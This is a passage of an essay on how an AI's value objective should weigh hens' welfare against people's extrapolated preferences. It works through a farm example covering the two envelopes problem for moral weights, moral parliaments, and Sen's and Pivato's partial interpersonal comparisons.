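Setting *k* to 0 and relying on people's concern for animals also avoids double counting. Yudkowsky recommends this for mammals. His first reason is that we could be wrong about how much they matter. If we are right, extrapolated people will decide to protect them, but a rule built in at the start might make a mistake permanent.

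He also thinks it is fair for people who care about animals to use some of their own influence to protect them, because the programmers have no particular reason to favour those people's view over anyone else's. He expects this to be enough. Once there is a superintelligence, most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

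The farm example supports this if the AI adds up the strength of people's preferences. Suppose two of the ten people have a concern of 2.5 units each and the other eight have none. The totals are still 70, 75 and 10, so Reform wins, although eight out of ten prefer the cages. Concern was concentrated in this way in Lusk and Norwood's auction, which produced usable results from 288 people. The average value was quite large, but only because of a small subset of bidders.

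However, the result depends on how much people happen to care. If all ten people had a concern of 0.3 instead of 0.5, Keep would win by 82 to 77. Moret's objection that animals would depend on human goodwill applies here.

Yudkowsky considers a similar danger for artificial people. He imagines that 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would want to own and hurt them. He would extrapolate everyone who contributed to building the AI and let them accept or reject the result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. So he would let a small group's values protect beings who have no vote. A positive *k* has a similar purpose, but it can also affect cases that aren't terrible enough for a veto.

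The AI researcher Stuart Russell has a different reason for counting only human preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can't fully state their values, so a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. According to his book *Human Compatible* (2019), these preferences cover everything a person might care about, so they include concern for animals. On this approach, a fixed *k* would be another value that the designers had tried to state in advance.

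Russell's approach works only if the AI interprets behaviour correctly. In Lusk and Norwood's study, the vast majority of participants preferred a free-range system for hens, yet at the time well over 90% of American eggs came from cages. Lusk and Norwood suggest that because one shopper's purchases hardly affect how hens live, people buy cheaper eggs and hope that others will pay for better ones. An AI that learned only from what people buy would conclude that they care much less about hens than they do. Carlier and Treich add that people may form convenient beliefs about animals' welfare to feel less guilty about eating meat. Extrapolation should correct both errors, but it can't add concern that people wouldn't have even on reflection.

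The hardest case for the hybrid is one where extrapolated people would reject the rate the designers fixed. Suppose the designers set *k* at 0.15 and the people, after full reflection, would choose 0.03. The AI would reform the farm even though people's considered moral view favoured the cages. Chang warns that a utilitarian who counts moral opinions becomes partly a "political pollster". If people could lower *k* as far as they liked, the hybrid would turn into Yudkowsky's proposal. If they can't, its defender has to claim that a hen's claim doesn't depend on human agreement, and that the designers, who haven't reflected as long, are more likely to be right about it. The second claim is hard to believe about a precise number but easier to believe about a low floor. The designers could therefore let extrapolated people revise *k* as long as it stays above a floor. Present opinion suggests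 that people would accept some floor but doesn't show how high it would be. Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Animal Welfare and Social Decisions*, found that a clear majority in a representative Swedish survey thought animal welfare should count in its own right. Faunalytics' *Making Space For Animals In Conventional Welfare Economics* reports that the answers implied a lower weight for animals' suffering than for humans'. In an American telephone survey that Lusk and Norwood describe, people were evenly divided on whether to end one human's suffering or that of about 11,500 farm animals.

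## Deciding when the exchange rate is uncertain

Designers who want the hens to count directly will probably end up with a range of values for *k*, like the one from the chicken estimates, with each of the farm's three options best in some part of the range. The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to average each option's scores across the possible cases, weighted by probability, and take the option with the highest average. With an exchange rate, though, the average depends on whether the human units or the hen units are held fixed across cases.

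### Two averages of the same rate

Suppose the AI thinks *k* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1. If it scores the options in people's units, as the formula for W does, it uses the average *k* of 0.505, and Sanctuary wins.

The AI could just as easily use hens' units by dividing every W by *k*. If it knew *k*, the ranking would not change. But it is uncertain about *k*, so it averages over the possible values. One unit of a person's utility is worth 100 hen units if *k* is 0.01 and 1 hen unit if *k* is 1, so the average is 50.5. The effective *k* is then 1/50.5, or about 0.02, and Keep wins.

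| Option | People's units, *k* = 0.01 | People's units, *k* = 1 | Average | Hens' units, *k* = 0.01 | Hens' units, *k* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cages | 94 | −500 | −203 | 9,400 | −500 | 4,450 |
| Reform | 79 | −20 | 29.5 | 7,900 | −20 | 3,940 |
| Sanctuary | 2 | 200 | 101 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The AI's beliefs are the same in both halves of the table. In people's units, the gap between the best and worst options is 92 if *k* is 0.01 and 700 if *k* is 1, so the average mostly reflects the case where hens matter a lot. In hens' units, the gaps are 9,200 and 700, so the average mostly reflects the case where *k* is 0.01. Switching to hens' units has the same effect as keeping people's units and raising the probability that *k* is 0.01 from 50% to 99%.

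Averaging in people's units always gives the ordinary mean of the possible values of *k*. Averaging in hens' units gives the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal), which is never larger, so using hens' units favours the people.

This is the two envelopes problem for moral weights, named after a puzzle about money. One envelope holds twice as much as another, and someone picks one. The other holds either half or double her amount, which averages 1.25 times as much, so it seems she should switch. After switching, she could argue the same way for switching back. Her mistake is to treat "my amount" as a fixed unit. If the envelopes hold 10 and 20 dollars, "my amount" is 20 when she loses by switching and 10 when she gains, so she would lose or gain the same 10 dollars.

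Brian Tomasik applied the puzzle to animals in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on his website Reducing Suffering. Someone can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. She is unsure whether every individual counts equally or whether an elephant counts a quarter as much as a human because it has about a quarter as many neurons, according to an old and mistaken estimate. If helping the human is worth 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 1/2, which averages 1.25. If helping the elephants is worth 1, helping the human is worth 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so each choice looks better than the other.

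Tomasik thinks this problem can be solved when the uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose someone cares only about one measurable thing, such as how many neurons fire per second in the brain's pleasure centres. Scientists have measured this in humans and set the human figure at 1, but the figure for two elephants is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The elephants' expected figure is then 1.25, so she should help them rather than the human. She has no reason to redo the calculation in elephant units, because only the elephants' figure is uncertain.

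He thinks doubt between two moral views is different, because multiplying all of one view's numbers by a constant doesn't change what that view recommends. If she multiplies the view that favours humans by 1,000, the elephants' average becomes 251 and the human's 500.5, so by those averages she should help the human. He therefore advises against averaging moral weights. Someone who thinks a chicken is equally likely to matter two thirds as much as a human or a tenth as much shouldn't conclude that it matters 0.38 times as much.

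### Human experience as the fixed point

St. Jules (2024), who shared Tomasik's scepticism until late 2023, argues in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* that most of the doubt about hens is factual. People know how bad pain is because they have felt it, and theories of what pain consists of don't change that. Learning that a human brain has 86 billion neurons and not 100 billion wouldn't make anyone's headache matter less. Theories about neurons or consciousness are attempts to explain something people already value and to predict which other beings have it. He compares this to discovering that ice is water, which means there is more water in the world but doesn't change the value of liquid water.

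On this view, the human unit should stay fixed while the estimate for hens varies. St. Jules credits this approach to Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver. Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges fit it because the human range is fixed at 1. People can't hold a hen's experience fixed in the same way because they understand it only by comparison with their own.

Measuring in hen units has another problem. If hens may feel nothing, then *k* may be 0, and one unit of a person's utility may be worth infinitely many hen units. Even a 1% chance of this would give the people total priority. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had the same problem in 2018 when comparing grants for humans with grants for chickens. When he measured value in improved human lives, a modest probability that chickens matter was enough to justify spending a lot on them, but when he measured it in improved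 chicken lives, a modest probability that humans matter astronomically more was enough to rule that spending out. He found the human measure more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it, which St. Jules's argument is meant to supply.

### What a low rate would mean

Because *k* is a ratio, it can be low for more than one reason. Perhaps hens feel little, or perhaps people have more at stake than anyone realised. Each explanation calls for a different average:

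| Why *k* would be 0.01 instead of 1 | Effective *k* | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Hens' stakes are 100 times smaller | 0.505 | Sanctuary |
| Hens' stakes are 10 times smaller and people's 10 times larger | 0.1 | Reform |
| People's stakes are 100 times larger | 0.02 | Keep cages |

So for each possible rate, the AI needs both the rate's probability and the conclusions it would reach about each side if it learned that the rate was correct.

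A commenter who once agreed with St. Jules challenges the argument in his post by imagining a robot that feels nothing and learns about pain from interviews. The robot could work out that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe, but not how bad either is in absolute terms. If it then briefly felt the pain of a stubbed toe, it would learn nothing about which theory of pain is right, because the theories predict only how pains compare. Suppose one theory holds that feeling grows in proportion to the number of neurons in a brain, and another that it grows with the square of that number. The commenter thinks the second theory could reasonably imply that humans feel far more than they do under the first. If so, someone has to estimate how much more before averaging across the theories.

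St. Jules replies that both theories are about the same human pain, much as Newton's and Einstein's theories are about the same gravity. This seems right for the neuron example. Someone with a headache who becomes convinced of the squared theory should change her mind about chickens' pain, since she has learned nothing about how much her head hurts. But an AI may have no experiences of its own, which would put it in the robot's position. Its designers would then have to tell it to adopt their human standpoint.

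### Aliens, neighbours and long shots

If humans should hold the value of their own experience fixed, so should everyone else. St. Jules considers aliens who assign the same probabilities as humans do. Humans, measuring in human units, would give the aliens more weight than the aliens give themselves, and the aliens, measuring in their own units, would do the same for humans.

Another commenter thinks this shows a mistake, because someone who didn't yet know whether she was human or alien could predict that she would later give something up to help the other species, whichever she turned out to be. In the commenter's more ordinary example, two people think bednets and deworming pills are equally promising, and each studies one. Afterwards each has a firm figure for her own subject and an uncertain one for the other, so each decides the other's is better in expectation and switches, giving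 up her expertise. They would have done better to promise in advance not to switch. St. Jules answers that humans and aliens have different evidence, since neither can feel what the other feels, and that they could trade to avoid the waste. He doesn't fully answer the point about promising in advance.

Hens have no competing view about how much humans matter, so this form of the disagreement can't arise on the farm. The same commenter points out that it can arise among the ten people. Each knows only her own pain, and if the others' pain could be either twice or half as intense, each should conclude that her neighbours matter more than she does. Since all ten would reach this conclusion about each other, the bias comes from the method and not from anything about the neighbours.

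A fixed human unit also gives unlikely possibilities a lot of influence. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that *k* is 0.1, which favours Reform, but leaves a 1% chance that hens are so sensitive that *k* is 20. The average is about 0.3, which favours Sanctuary. The problem would be much worse for an AI considering insects or possible digital minds. St. Jules agrees, but blames maximizing expected value, not the choice of unit. He would give weight to more cautious ways of handling risk and apply them consistently, so an AI that ignores a 1% chance that chickens matter should also refuse to spend everything on a project for humans that has a 1% chance of working.

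### When the human side is a preference

These arguments are about felt welfare, but the hybrid objective represents people by their extrapolated preferences. Nobody knows those preferences directly, because nobody has yet done the extra thinking that extrapolation assumes.

St. Jules accepts that there is more than one human thing to hold fixed. A particular pain might matter half as much as a particular considered preference, or twice as much, with equal probability. Holding the pain fixed makes the preference worth 1.25 times as much as the pain on average, while holding the preference fixed makes the pain worth 1.25 times as much as the preference. Both are human, so the advice to use human units doesn't determine which one to hold fixed.

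The choice of which unit to hold fixed can decide what happens to the farm. Suppose the AI has averaged over its doubts about hens' feelings and set *r*, the rate between hens' feelings and people's, at 0.5. It thinks *e*, the rate between people's feelings and their preferences, is equally likely to be 0.02 or 2, so *k* is again 0.01 or 1. With the preference unit fixed, the average *k* is 0.505 and Sanctuary wins. With the human feeling fixed, one unit of preference is worth 50 or 0.5 units of feeling, which averages 25.25. The effective *k* is then 0.5/25.25, or about 0.02, and Keep wins.

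The AI need not average in preference units just because the formula for W uses them, though a defender might argue that it should. The choice of unit for W was only a convention while *k* had a single value, and the reasons for counting people by their preferences don't show that a preference unit is the same size under every value of *k* the AI considers possible.

The doubt about *e* is partly factual. There may be a fact about how much a well-informed, reflective person would give up to escape a certain pain, and an AI could gather evidence about it. But choices alone don't show whether someone who would give up very little minds pain less than other people or cares more about everything else, and what the AI should hold fixed depends on which is true. The two-step rate also assumes that equally intense feelings deserve equal weight, a moral claim that no evidence about hens or people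 would settle. So the argument for fixed human units supports averaging over *r*, but not over the rest of *k*.

The same problem can arise within one person's preferences, without any comparison to hens. Tomasik gives an example from AlexMennen. Someone prefers B to A and C to B, but isn't sure whether the gap between A and C is 2 or 10 times the gap between A and B, and thinks the two equally likely. She can have B for certain, or a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If her unit is the gap from A to B, B is worth 1 and the gamble averages 1.2, so the gamble looks better. If her unit is the gap from A to C, B averages 0.3 and the gamble is worth 0.2, so B looks better. An AI that is unsure what she would want after reflection, which Yudkowsky calls spread, would face this problem for each of the ten people.

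St. Jules suggests doing the calculation separately for each thing one might hold fixed, and combining the results by a method that needs no common unit. He expects chickens to do reasonably well in each calculation. If every moral reason is at least half as likely to apply to a chicken as to a human, and has at least a hundredth of the strength when it does, then a chicken's expected weight is at least 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005 of a human's. With a *k* of 0.005, the objective would keep the farm's 100 hens in their cages, but it would favour the reform if the ten people kept more than 800 hens.

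### Letting the rival rates bargain

An AI can use a moral parliament, which needs no common unit. It imagines a delegate for each view and lets the delegates bargain. Tomasik prefers this to averaging. He pictures one faction in his mind that weights a chicken at two thirds of a human and another that weights it at a tenth, and he lets each spend part of his resources on its own projects.

On the farm, one delegate believes that *k* is 0.01 and the other that it is 1. Suppose that if they can't agree, they toss a coin between their favourites, Keep and Sanctuary. The first delegate scores the coin toss at 48 on average and the reform at 79, while the second scores them at −150 and −20. Both prefer the reform, and neither needs to know how large the other's units are. The reform is also better for the people and the hens, since the coin toss gives each person 5 units on average and each hen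 −2, while the reform gives them 8 and −1.

The delegate for the high rate has less reason to compromise when it is more likely to win the lottery. Both delegates prefer the reform to the lottery as long as the probability that *k* is 1 lies between about 16% and 69%. Outside that range, one of them prefers the lottery. The result also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the cages stay, the delegate for the low rate already has what it wants and can refuse to bargain.

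Two quicker fixes give similar results. Tomasik tries the zero-one rule, which is the range rule applied to moral views. In his elephant case it produces a tie. On the farm, Reform scores 0.76 on average and the other two 0.5 each, but the scores would change with the list of options, as they did when the rule compared people with hens directly. A commenter on St. Jules's post suggests the geometric mean, which for 0.01 and 1 is 0.1. It is the same in either side's units and also favours Reform. St. Jules objects that it is unprincipled and doesn't maximize expected value. It also becomes zero if there is any chance that *k* is zero. As the middle row of the earlier table shows, it assumes in this case that half of the disagreement, as a multiple, is about hens and half about people.

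### Ranking options without a single rate

Sen proposed working with the range itself instead of averaging it into one number. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), he observed that economists had treated welfare comparisons between people as either fully possible or impossible, while everyday judgments fall in between. In his example, which Pivato recounts in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010), nobody needs a precise unit of welfare to judge whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans.

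Sen proposed weighting each person's welfare and allowing more than one set of weights. One outcome ranks above another only if it has the higher weighted total under every allowed set. The allowed weights form a convex cone, so any mixture of two allowed sets is also allowed, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes nothing. On the farm there are two weights, one for people and one for hens, and their ratio is *k*, so the cone is a range of values for *k*.

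W changes in a straight line as *k* changes, so the AI only has to compare two options at the ends of the range. If one is ahead at both ends, it is ahead everywhere in between. Suppose the range is 0.05 to 0.2. Keep scores 70 at the bottom and −20 at the top, Reform scores 75 and 60, and Sanctuary scores 10 and 40. Reform is ahead of both others at both ends, so the AI should choose it. The AI can't rank Keep against Sanctuary, since Keep is ahead at the bottom and Sanctuary at the top, but it doesn't need that ranking to choose Reform.

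If the range is 0.01 to 1, none of the three options loses to another throughout. The scores are 94, 79 and 2 at the bottom and −500, −20 and 200 at the top, which is the opposite order. Intermediate ranges can rule out one option:

| Range of *k* | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.2 | Keep, Sanctuary | Reform |
| 0.02 to 0.2 | Sanctuary | Keep, Reform |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | Keep | Reform, Sanctuary |
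| 0.01 to 1 | None | Keep, Reform, Sanctuary |

Even the widest range can reject options that a rule requiring everyone to agree can't. Suppose the people could gain 0.05 units each from a painful procedure that lowers each caged hen's welfare by one unit. The people gain 0.5 in total and the hens lose 100, so the procedure does net harm at any *k* above 0.005. A unanimity rule couldn't reject it, because the people benefit.

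Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, showed how to find the least amount of comparison needed to rank a given pair of options. The AI only has to know whether *k* is above 0.04 to choose between the cages and the reform, and whether it is above about 0.27 to choose between the reform and the sanctuary.

People can judge these thresholds without thinking about *k*. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, uses rough comparisons between changes, such as the judgment that one person's improvement is greater than another's. He ranks one policy above another only if its total gain is greater under every utility function that fits those judgments. The more judgments people can agree on, the fewer functions fit and the more complete the ranking becomes. The farm has ten hens per person, so the reform beats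 the cages if a hen's gain from leaving the cage is worth more than a tenth of what a person gives up for the reform. A similar comparison, also using a tenth, decides between the reform and the sanctuary. Someone with no opinion about hedonic units might still be confident about the first comparison.

### Where rough comparisons come from

Pivato argues that people can make some rough comparisons between minds because they already do so in their own lives. An adult can judge that she enjoys the piano more than she did as a teenager, even though her tastes and beliefs have changed so much that she is in some ways a different person. Someone deciding whether to go to university or accept treatment for depression compares the lives of several possible future selves. He then shows how to compare a wider range of minds by combining the judgments of different people, each of whom compares accurately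 only among minds close to her own.

Such a chain probably could not extend to a hen. Neighbouring human minds overlap a great deal, and some people have experienced both of the states being compared. But nobody remembers being a hen, and no series of remembered selves connects a person to one. Linking people to hens therefore requires other evidence, such as the indirect evidence behind welfare ranges.

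A chain of such links connecting everyone can be enough for the AI. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, let both individuals and groups have incomplete preferences. They assume that if two separate groups both prefer one option, the two groups together prefer it too. This implies a "no arbitrage" condition, which requires exchange rates between individuals to be consistent, like those between currencies. If one unit of Ann's is worth ten of the first hen's, and the two hens' units are equal, then one unit of Ann's must also be worth ten of the second hen's. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with independent prospects*, state a simplified version of the main result. If pairs of individuals can each rank every option jointly, and a chain of such pairs connects everyone, then the whole group can rank every option.

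The farm example already assumes links among the ten people and among the 100 hens, so a single link between one person and one hen would complete the ranking. If that link is known only as a range, that range is the only uncertainty it adds to the ranking. These theorems are about individuals who choose among lotteries, so the AI would again have to use the welfare figures in place of the hens' choices.

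Human preferences can be incomplete too. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) point out that people sometimes cannot rank their options, which resembles what Yudkowsky calls muddle. Suppose extrapolation shows only that the reform is worth between 7 and 9 to each person, not exactly 8. The threshold between Keep and Reform could then be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06. With *k* between 0.05 and 0.2, the AI could no longer rule out keeping the cages.

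### How wide the range should be

The designers still have to use judgment, but to choose a range instead of a single rate. A wider range is easier to defend but leaves more choices undecided. With *e* at 0.5, an *r* between 0.1 and 1 would mean a *k* of 0.05 to 0.5, which rules out the cages. But Rethink Priorities' researchers gave a substantial probability to lower values of *r*, and the designers would have to decide how much of that probability they can ignore. The method also treats all values in the range alike. If the lower end is 0.039, the AI can't reject the cages, however unlikely the designers think values that low are.

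A wide range can still settle a decision if one side has far more at stake. Pivato thinks rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. The farm's thresholds fall as the flock grows. With 10,000 hens and the same losses to the same ten people, Reform overtakes Keep at a *k* of 0.0004 and Sanctuary overtakes Reform at about 0.0027. The range from 0.01 to 1, which didn't settle the choice for 100 hens, then favours Sanctuary throughout. This leaves out the shoppers who would pay more for eggs or go without, and their losses would raise the thresholds. But it suggests that disagreement over *k* matters most for small farms and for reforms that cause people large losses per hen.

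### An AI that has to act

An AI in charge of the farm must act even if its ranking is incomplete. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. He distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. In his 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice*, he argues that reasoning can properly end with a maximal option. Reform is optimal if *k* is known to lie between 0.05 and 0.2, but if *k* could be anywhere between 0.01 and 1, all three options are maximal and none is optimal.

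Being maximal is a weak requirement. Suppose the only reform available were a more expensive one that left each person at 3 instead of 8. It would be worse than Keep at any *k* up to 0.125 and worse than Sanctuary at any higher *k*, so it would not be best at any exchange rate. But it would be maximal, because neither Keep nor Sanctuary beats it across the whole range from 0.01 to 1. The designers could also require an option to be best at some admissible rate, which would exclude this reform.

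Choosing arbitrarily among maximal options can also go wrong over time. If *k* ranges from 0.01 to 1, the AI could replace the reform with the cages, since neither is better at every *k* in that range. Later it could replace the cages with a wasteful version of the reform that leaves each person 0.1 worse off than the original did. Each step is permissible, but the farm ends up worse than it started at every *k* in the range. The AI could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, but its choices would then also depend on the farm's history, not just its present state.

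An AI that ran many farms would have a similar problem if it picked a policy at random for each. If half the farms kept their cages and the other half became sanctuaries, the people and the hens would both be worse off on average than if all the farms reformed. So the AI has a reason to use one policy for all similar farms, even when it can't tell which policy is best.

The AI could use a tie-breaking rule, but this can reintroduce the two envelopes problem. One common rule is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one. In people's units, the greatest regrets for exchange rates from 0.01 to 1 are 700 for Keep, 220 for Reform and 92 for Sanctuary, so the AI would choose Sanctuary. In hens' units they are 700, 1,500 and 9,200, so it would choose Keep.

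Doing nothing is not neutral either. Yudkowsky's rule of leaving disputed matters alone works for pizza toppings, but on the farm it means keeping the cages, which is one of the three options in dispute. If the AI does nothing whenever its ranking is incomplete, every unresolved case is decided against the hens, and the designers have in effect set *k* at the bottom of its range.

A better reason to favour one of the remaining options is that it keeps the others open. The ten people could probably bring back the cages after a reform, or turn the reformed farm into a sanctuary, while a business that has closed is hard to restart. Waiting would also let the AI learn more about how hens feel. But waiting in cages is bad for the hens, so this argument favours Reform over Keep only if the reform is cheap to reverse.

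Finally, the AI could let people choose among the options that the range doesn't rule out. This resembles the proposal to let extrapolated people revise *k* above a floor. If they considered only their own income and comfort, they would choose the remaining option that was best for them. With a range of 0.05 to 0.5 they would choose the reform, and with 0.01 to 1 they would keep the cages. The top of the range would then not affect which of the three farm options they chose, so the designers would need to defend only the lower end. If each person also had the half unit of concern for the hens' average welfare assumed earlier, they would choose the reform under either range.
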